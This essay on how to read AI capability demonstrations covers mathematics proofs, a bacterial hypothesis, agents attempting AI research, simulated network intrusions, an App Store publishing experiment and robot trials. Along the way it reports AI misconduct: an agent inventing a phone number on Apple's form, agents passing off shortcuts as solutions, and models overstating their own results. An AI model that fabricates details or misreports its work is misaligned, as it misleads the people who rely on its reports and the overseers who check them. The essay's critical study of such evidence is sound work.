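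A mathematician also can't use the 9.3% to estimate how likely the model is to solve a particular problem, since the rate depends on how OpenAI chose its 4,000 problems. Nor does it measure how often the model produced a convincing but wrong proof, which was the subject of Wood's warning. On the other 3,600 or so problems, the model may have admitted every time that it had failed, or it may have written hundreds of bad proofs that OpenAI filtered out. A mathematician using the model without that filter would have to find the errors alone.

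OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they considered normal for research at that level. The withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the manuscripts, but that is a minimum, since nobody can read hundreds of research papers in a day. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes the Leiden Declaration, in which 16 mathematicians had warned against announcing AI results before others could evaluate them.

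Checking proofs by computer should help with this. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. None of the three withdrawn papers had any. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem written in the code is true, apart from the small risk of a bug in Lean or of code written to exploit one. But someone still has to check that the theorem in the code is the one in the paper.

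In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Xena says that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from later in the paper. The corollary is "already an impressive achievement", and OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but readers who see "checked in Lean" beside a famous conjecture may assume that the proof of the conjecture was checked.

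The October release also removed part of Gowers's doubt from May. Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, so the model could do more than find constructions by luck. Gowers had predicted that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to explain away.

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of the results, but had no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

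### A hypothesis about bacteria

Outside mathematics, a correct answer can take years to confirm. In February 2025 Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini-based agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. The story that spread came from José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, whose team had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA get into many different species of bacteria. Their unpublished finding was that the DNA travels in shells that pick up tails from different viruses, and each kind of tail gives it access to different bacteria. Penadés put the question to the co-scientist, and within two days it had ranked the same explanation first among five. He was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said no.

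The BBC reported that AI had solved in two days a problem that took scientists years. The following month, New Scientist reported that the system had been given a 2023 paper by Penadés's team, which described how this DNA takes tails from viruses. At the time, the researchers thought the DNA could take tails only from viruses in the same cell. The new discovery was that it could also use tails from outside the cell. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces were already in print in different places, and that the system had put them together.

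The co-scientist reached a correct conclusion before it was published, but the step it took was much smaller than the headlines implied. Comparing the system's two days with the team's several years is also misleading, because the team spent much of that time on experiments and the system started with some of their results. The system may have benefited from not sharing the researchers' assumption about where the tails came from, which is one way such a tool can help.

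People could see at once that the answer was right, but only because Penadés's team had already done the laboratory work. Any other biologist would have had five untested hypotheses, with this one ranked first.

### AI doing AI research

One way to repeat the Penadés test with less risk of leaked answers is to give agents a question whose answer researchers have found but not yet published. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind using two unpublished AI papers. The researchers who wrote those papers set out their main research questions, and agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The same researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both.

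The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after quick tests on poor or made-up data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never really changed course again. When they reviewed their own drafts, they spotted many of the problems the experts later raised, but added caveats instead of doing better experiments. They also stopped with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

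Two rejections in two tries are weak evidence about the true success rate, which could be as high as 78% by the same calculation that gives a lower limit after a run of successes. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that some of them are known for doubting predictions of explosive AI progress. The logs are more persuasive than the verdicts, because abandoning a good idea after a bad test is a mistake regardless of who reviews the paper.

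In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a test in which models tried to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

The models themselves, rather than journalists or marketers, overstated these results in their write-ups. Someone who read only the write-ups would have seen two success stories. Epoch could correct them because it had the measurements. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores mix invention with recall. Confusion between the two also caused the trouble over the Erdős problems.

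These results are consistent with the mathematical ones. A model working on a proof can test each step against logic, and its user can discard whatever fails. An agent doing open-ended research has to decide which questions are worth pursuing and when a disappointing experiment should count against an idea, and it has no quick way to check these decisions. Kirgis and colleagues expect fast progress where success is easy to verify, and they plan to repeat their tests with newer models.

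### Simulated company networks

Computer security resembles mathematics in this respect, since it is usually clear whether an attempt to take over a network has worked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks to test whether AI agents can take control of them. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take control of one, a small network with weak defences.

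From that success alone, a sceptic could fairly say that a small, weakly defended network was a poor guide to real companies. Someone more worried could say that a model had just done the whole job for the first time, and that the next models would do it on harder networks.

The second reading was right. On 1 December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models had compromised the network without help in every completed run. The network was hardened, and its designers had not planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded on it. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

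The conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. A real company might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. The result also covers only completed runs, not every run started.

Even with those reservations, this is a much stronger result than the one in April. The institute chose the task, ran it repeatedly and reported an earlier model's failures, so readers can tell a reliable ability from a lucky run. Models went from a first success on an easy network to repeated success on the hardest one in less than eight months. The early success did not prove that this would happen, but anyone who dismissed it because the network was easy would have badly underestimated what models could do by the end of the year. The institute says the December result supports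 OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk.

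## How to read a capability demonstration

As the tests on simulated company networks showed, someone who ignores single successes until there is a success rate may find out too late.

Kapoor and colleagues, who examined the arguments over Cursor's browser and Anthropic's compiler, want researchers to run more and better tests of what they call open-world evaluation. In these tests, an agent attempts a long, realistic task once or a few times, and people judge the result by closely studying what the agent did.

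They base their case partly on the faults of benchmarks. A benchmark task needs a precise description and an automatic check, and developers can train a model on anything that has both. Scores may then rise faster than the model's usefulness on messier work. Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. An agent that could book a flight may fail because the website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. In a single long test, a person can solve the puzzle and let the agent continue, but this is impractical for hundreds of tasks.

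Cost is the other reason. Anthropic's compiler project cost about $20,000, so running it 100 times would cost about $2 million and would still measure success on only one task. For work of this size, developers often have to choose between doing a few runs and doing none.

### An app in the App Store

In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to publish an iPhone app in Apple's App Store. Many tests had already covered writing code, but this one mainly tested whether the agent could handle the paperwork, which includes security certificates, a public privacy policy, questionnaires and a review by Apple's staff.

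The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a computer for days at a time. The researchers gave it a virtual Mac and the accounts it would need. They told it that this was a test, that some requests for help were fine, and that they would count unnecessary ones. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50. Two dry runs, which stopped before contacting Apple, exposed faults in the setup.

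In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to write a simple app for breathing exercises, post a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit the app. It then checked for a decision every five minutes until Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that was for building and submitting the app. Checking cost $35 an hour at first, which would have come to $8,400 over ten days. Partway through, the agent, without being told to, found a way to cut this to $3 an hour.

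The agent made two errors. It couldn't find login details that the researchers had given it, so a person had to help. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for the real one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the researchers noticed the false number only when they checked again later. They suggest that the agent may have invented the number because it had detected that it was being tested.

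People stepped in four other times because of Apple's rules or faults in the setup. For example, Apple deliberately stops software from approving certain login requests. The published app works well, except that its sound switch does nothing.

The claim that an AI agent published an app on its own is therefore only nearly true. One success in one full attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, even if we ignore the help the agent received. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment couldn't test how the agent would handle a rejection, which might be the hardest part of the process.

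Kapoor and colleagues concede that tests like theirs are bad at comparing models, because luck can affect a result more than the choice of model does. Nobody can repeat the test under identical conditions, since websites change and a later agent might find a published solution online. The logs of an agent's actions can be too long to read in full, and judging the result may take an expert.

Because of these limits, they advise researchers to state in advance what a test is meant to measure, record when and why people step in, and publish the cost and the logs. They also suggest having a second agent monitor the first as it works, which might have caught the false phone number before Apple received it.

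What a success shows about an AI system can depend on how much people helped it. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment in which two coding agents tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed when working alone and tried to pass off shortcuts as solutions. One of them succeeded when a person guided it. Announcing that success without mentioning the person's help would have been badly misleading.

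A developer who tries a task six times, fixes the setup after each failure and films the sixth attempt can describe the first five as dry runs. If they were attempts at the same task, the success rate should be calculated over all six.

### Best case, average and dependable performance

The App Store experiment tested best-case performance, meaning what an agent can do with a generous budget and people to clear minor obstacles. Most benchmarks report average performance, the share of single attempts that succeed. Dependable performance is the share of tasks a system gets right every time, even when the details change slightly.

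The gap between average and dependable performance persists on easy questions and in the best models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that test the same skill but vary details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used those answers to estimate the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a group four times.

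The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They got at least one answer right in every group of 16, but they got all 16 right in an average of 85.8% of groups. The least consistent of the 18 models got all 16 right in only 18.6% of groups, although it got at least one right in almost 99%.

If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in certain questions. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, so users can learn to double-check a model's answers about pictures.

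Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had got it wrong at least once, so the 85.8% doesn't cover the many easy questions that those models always answered correctly. It also doesn't show that the best models are worse than people, because nobody asked a person the same question repeatedly and there is no human figure to compare with it. The researchers did have four people answer one question from each group, using only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. The best models scored higher than that on a single try, even though the researchers had dropped questions that more than one of the four people got wrong.

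Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues found that reliability has improved slowly. This is a serious problem for agents that take many steps, because they have more chances to go wrong than a model answering one question. One of the paper's measures, how well an agent's confidence predicts its failures, can matter more than a few points of accuracy. Suppose one agent processes 90 of 100 invoices correctly and flags the ten it got wrong, while another gets 95 right and flags none. An accountant would have to check only ten invoices from the first agent, but all 100 from the second to find its five mistakes.

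### Precautions and purchases

How much evidence a reader needs depends on what they will do with it. Apple has to worry about people using agents to flood its store with junk. At $25 per attempt, a spammer whose agent succeeded only one time in 20 would pay $500 for each app that got through, and might still make a profit. Nobody else would see the failures. Apple therefore has reason to prepare even without knowing the agent's success rate. Kapoor and colleagues told the company about their result a month before publishing it.

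A small business that wants an agent to publish its app, unlike the spammer, needs to know how often the agent succeeds, what mistakes it makes and whether it saves money once the cost of checking its work is included. The invented phone number is a bigger problem for the business than for the spammer, because the business's name would be on the form. Evidence that an agent can publish an app isn't enough to establish these things, just as the correct diagnoses in Nairobi didn't show how much AI Consult helped the average patient.

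Security has the same asymmetry. If an attacker's agent breaks in on 5% of attempts and can make 100 independent attempts unnoticed, it is almost certain to get in at least once. A company using the same agent to test its own defences would find it unreliable.

Precautions also have drawbacks. Stricter checks in the App Store would delay honest developers, and restricting a model's use after one alarming test might keep it from people it would help. AI companies can also benefit from reports that their products are dangerously capable, since these make the products sound powerful. If every such report led to new restrictions, they would accumulate whether or not the dangers were real.

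The objection is right about expensive precautions but has little force against cheap ones. Suppose a precaution would prevent $50 million of damage if a feared ability turned out to be real and someone misused it. If the precaution costs $1 million, it is worth paying for when the chance of both happening is above 2%. If it costs $20 million, the chance has to be above 40%. A single well-documented success can easily justify spending $1 million, but will seldom justify spending $20 million on its own.

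Warning Apple took almost no effort, and Apple could ignore the warning if it was wrong. Requiring identity checks on every submission would need better evidence, such as a count of how many junk apps were arriving and how many the existing review missed. Repeating the test also takes little effort, and it helps to show whether a more burdensome response is needed. But it takes time, and models can improve a great deal in a few months.

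### Viral failures

In 2024 people shared screenshots of ChatGPT insisting that there were two r's in "strawberry". It made this mistake because language models process text in chunks that are usually longer than one letter, so they don't directly receive the spelling. Many people took the mistake as proof that the models couldn't really think. But models that work through a problem before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 that September, could write out the letters and count them, and usually got the answer right.

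Viral failures go through the same selection as viral successes. If a system answers a simple question correctly 99.9% of the time and 1,000 people each ask it once, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will get a wrong answer to post. The 999 or so correct answers won't attract attention.

A single failure is also weaker evidence about a system's ability than a single success, because a system that can do a task may still fail at it sometimes. But one failure is enough to disprove a promise that a system never makes a certain kind of mistake. This is why Watson's suggestion of bevacizumab for a man with severe bleeding was serious.

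A model's later success on a famous failure can mislead as well, because the model may have learned the answer from articles about the mistake. A better test uses new questions of the same type. Kelly and colleagues did this in *Humanity's First Exam*. They collected widely shared posts about models' elementary mistakes, identified the skills involved, and wrote new questions to test them. They also required that a wrong answer have "shock value". With a known number of questions, the test could measure how often models made such mistakes, and the best of the newer models passed most of it.

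Reports of failure can also go out of date quickly, even when they are accurate. In August 2025 Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could control a robot dog without help, and the model got stuck trying to connect to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported in *Project Fetch* that Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times as fast as the quickest human team on all the tasks the original human participants had completed. They added that language models had not solved robotics.

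### What medical researchers have to report

Medicine has checklists for reporting early results with AI, and most demonstrations would fall short of them. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers small early studies in which clinicians use an AI system with real patients. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, covers randomised trials and adds 14 items to the general checklist for trial reports. Many medical journals ask researchers to follow such guidelines.

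Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should report which version of the system they used, how they selected its input data, and how they handled poor-quality data. In the Thai eye clinics, that last requirement would have meant reporting the rejected photographs, which an accuracy figure alone would have left out. Researchers should also report what skills users need and how the system's output affected decisions. They should analyse the system's errors or explain why they didn't.

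DECIDE-AI suits demonstrations better because it was written for systems that are still changing. Researchers should report any modifications made during the study and the reasons for them, so a developer who followed it could not fix a system between attempts without disclosing it. They should also report significant errors and malfunctions, cases in which users departed from the system's advice, and how users' performance changed as they gained experience.

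Researchers can report every item on either checklist and still have too few patients or an unfair comparison. Demanding a full clinical report for every video of a robot would be excessive, but a short paragraph under the video could give the version, the number of attempts, the definition of success and the amount of human help. These details are often what a reader most needs.

### A robot in a car factory

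On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called its most capable model for controlling robots (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). In the most striking result, a humanoid robot sorted car parts with 96% success in a trial with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik.

According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Apptronik's Apollo 2 robot worked on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It took metal brackets from bins of loose parts in the order the line needed them and put them in the matching containers. One Gemini model kept track of the overall job while another moved the arms and hands. The companies called the work a proof of concept.

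凤凰网科技 also notes that DeepMind did not disclose details such as the number of trials, how long the task took and the pace of the production line. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, points out the same omissions. 宋's article also doesn't define success, count the times a person stepped in, or give a figure for the workers who normally do the job.

The number of trials matters because a 96% success rate could mean 24 successes out of 25 or 960 out of 1,000. With 25 trials, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 80%, while with 1,000 it would be between about 95% and 97%.

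The definition of success could matter even more. Suppose a container needs ten brackets and errors are independent. A 96% success rate per bracket would mean that only about 66% of containers are completely right, while a 96% rate per container would mean that the robot handles each bracket correctly about 99.6% of the time.

Nobody can tell how much trouble a 4% failure rate would cause without knowing the pace of the line. A robot that filled one container a minute would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. That might be acceptable if the robot detected and corrected its mistakes, but less so if a worker further down the line found the wrong bracket.

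宋 quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that a few weeks of extra training greatly improved the model, and that it did only slightly worse after moving to the real production lines. This is encouraging, because robots often struggle outside the laboratory. But Apptronik makes the robot, and 宋 doesn't say how much performance dropped.

DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the task. An increase of 100% means that the rate doubled, which could be from 45% to 90% or from 5% to 10%. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a humanoid robot using an earlier model, Gemini Robotics 2, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, 36% of attempts to screw one in, and 32% of attempts to use a dustpan. A genuine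 video of the robot unscrewing a bulb would have given a poor idea of what it could do with its hands.

The trial is good evidence that a humanoid robot can do this job in a working factory, but the reports on it give too little detail to judge whether Mercedes-Benz should buy more.

Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), which gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That looks much worse than the Google model's result, but the two tests have too little in common to show that Google's model is far better at controlling robots.

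| | Car factory | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Apollo 2, real | Unitree G1, simulated |
| Software | Two Gemini models, with weeks of extra training | A general language model that writes and runs code |
| Tasks | Sorting metal brackets | Ten household and industrial tasks |
| Attempts | Not disclosed | 10 per task |
| Success | 96% | 61% |

The language models got five practice episodes on each task and could keep only the notes and code they had written. Each scored episode took place in a new scene, with a different room, lighting and layout. A factory is much more predictable, which makes the job easier, but real metal parts can cause problems that a simulator leaves out.

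The 61% is also an average of very different results. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. Like every other model, it walked to its goal every time without knocking into packages. Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes, so it succeeded in only 21 of the other 60 episodes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine and left it there.

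The conveyor task is probably the closest of the ten to the work at Mercedes-Benz. If OpenAI had published only that result, it could truthfully have announced a 100% success rate on an industrial task, and readers would not have learned about the laundry results. With ten successes in ten tries, the true rate could still be as low as 74%.

Artificial Analysis's number is less impressive but more informative, because the company also reported the number of attempts, the definition of success for each task and the tasks that every model failed. A fair comparison of the two systems would require the same robot, tasks and amount of practice. Google has opened Gemini Robotics 2.5 to its robotics partners, so an outside tester would probably need the company's help to run that comparison.
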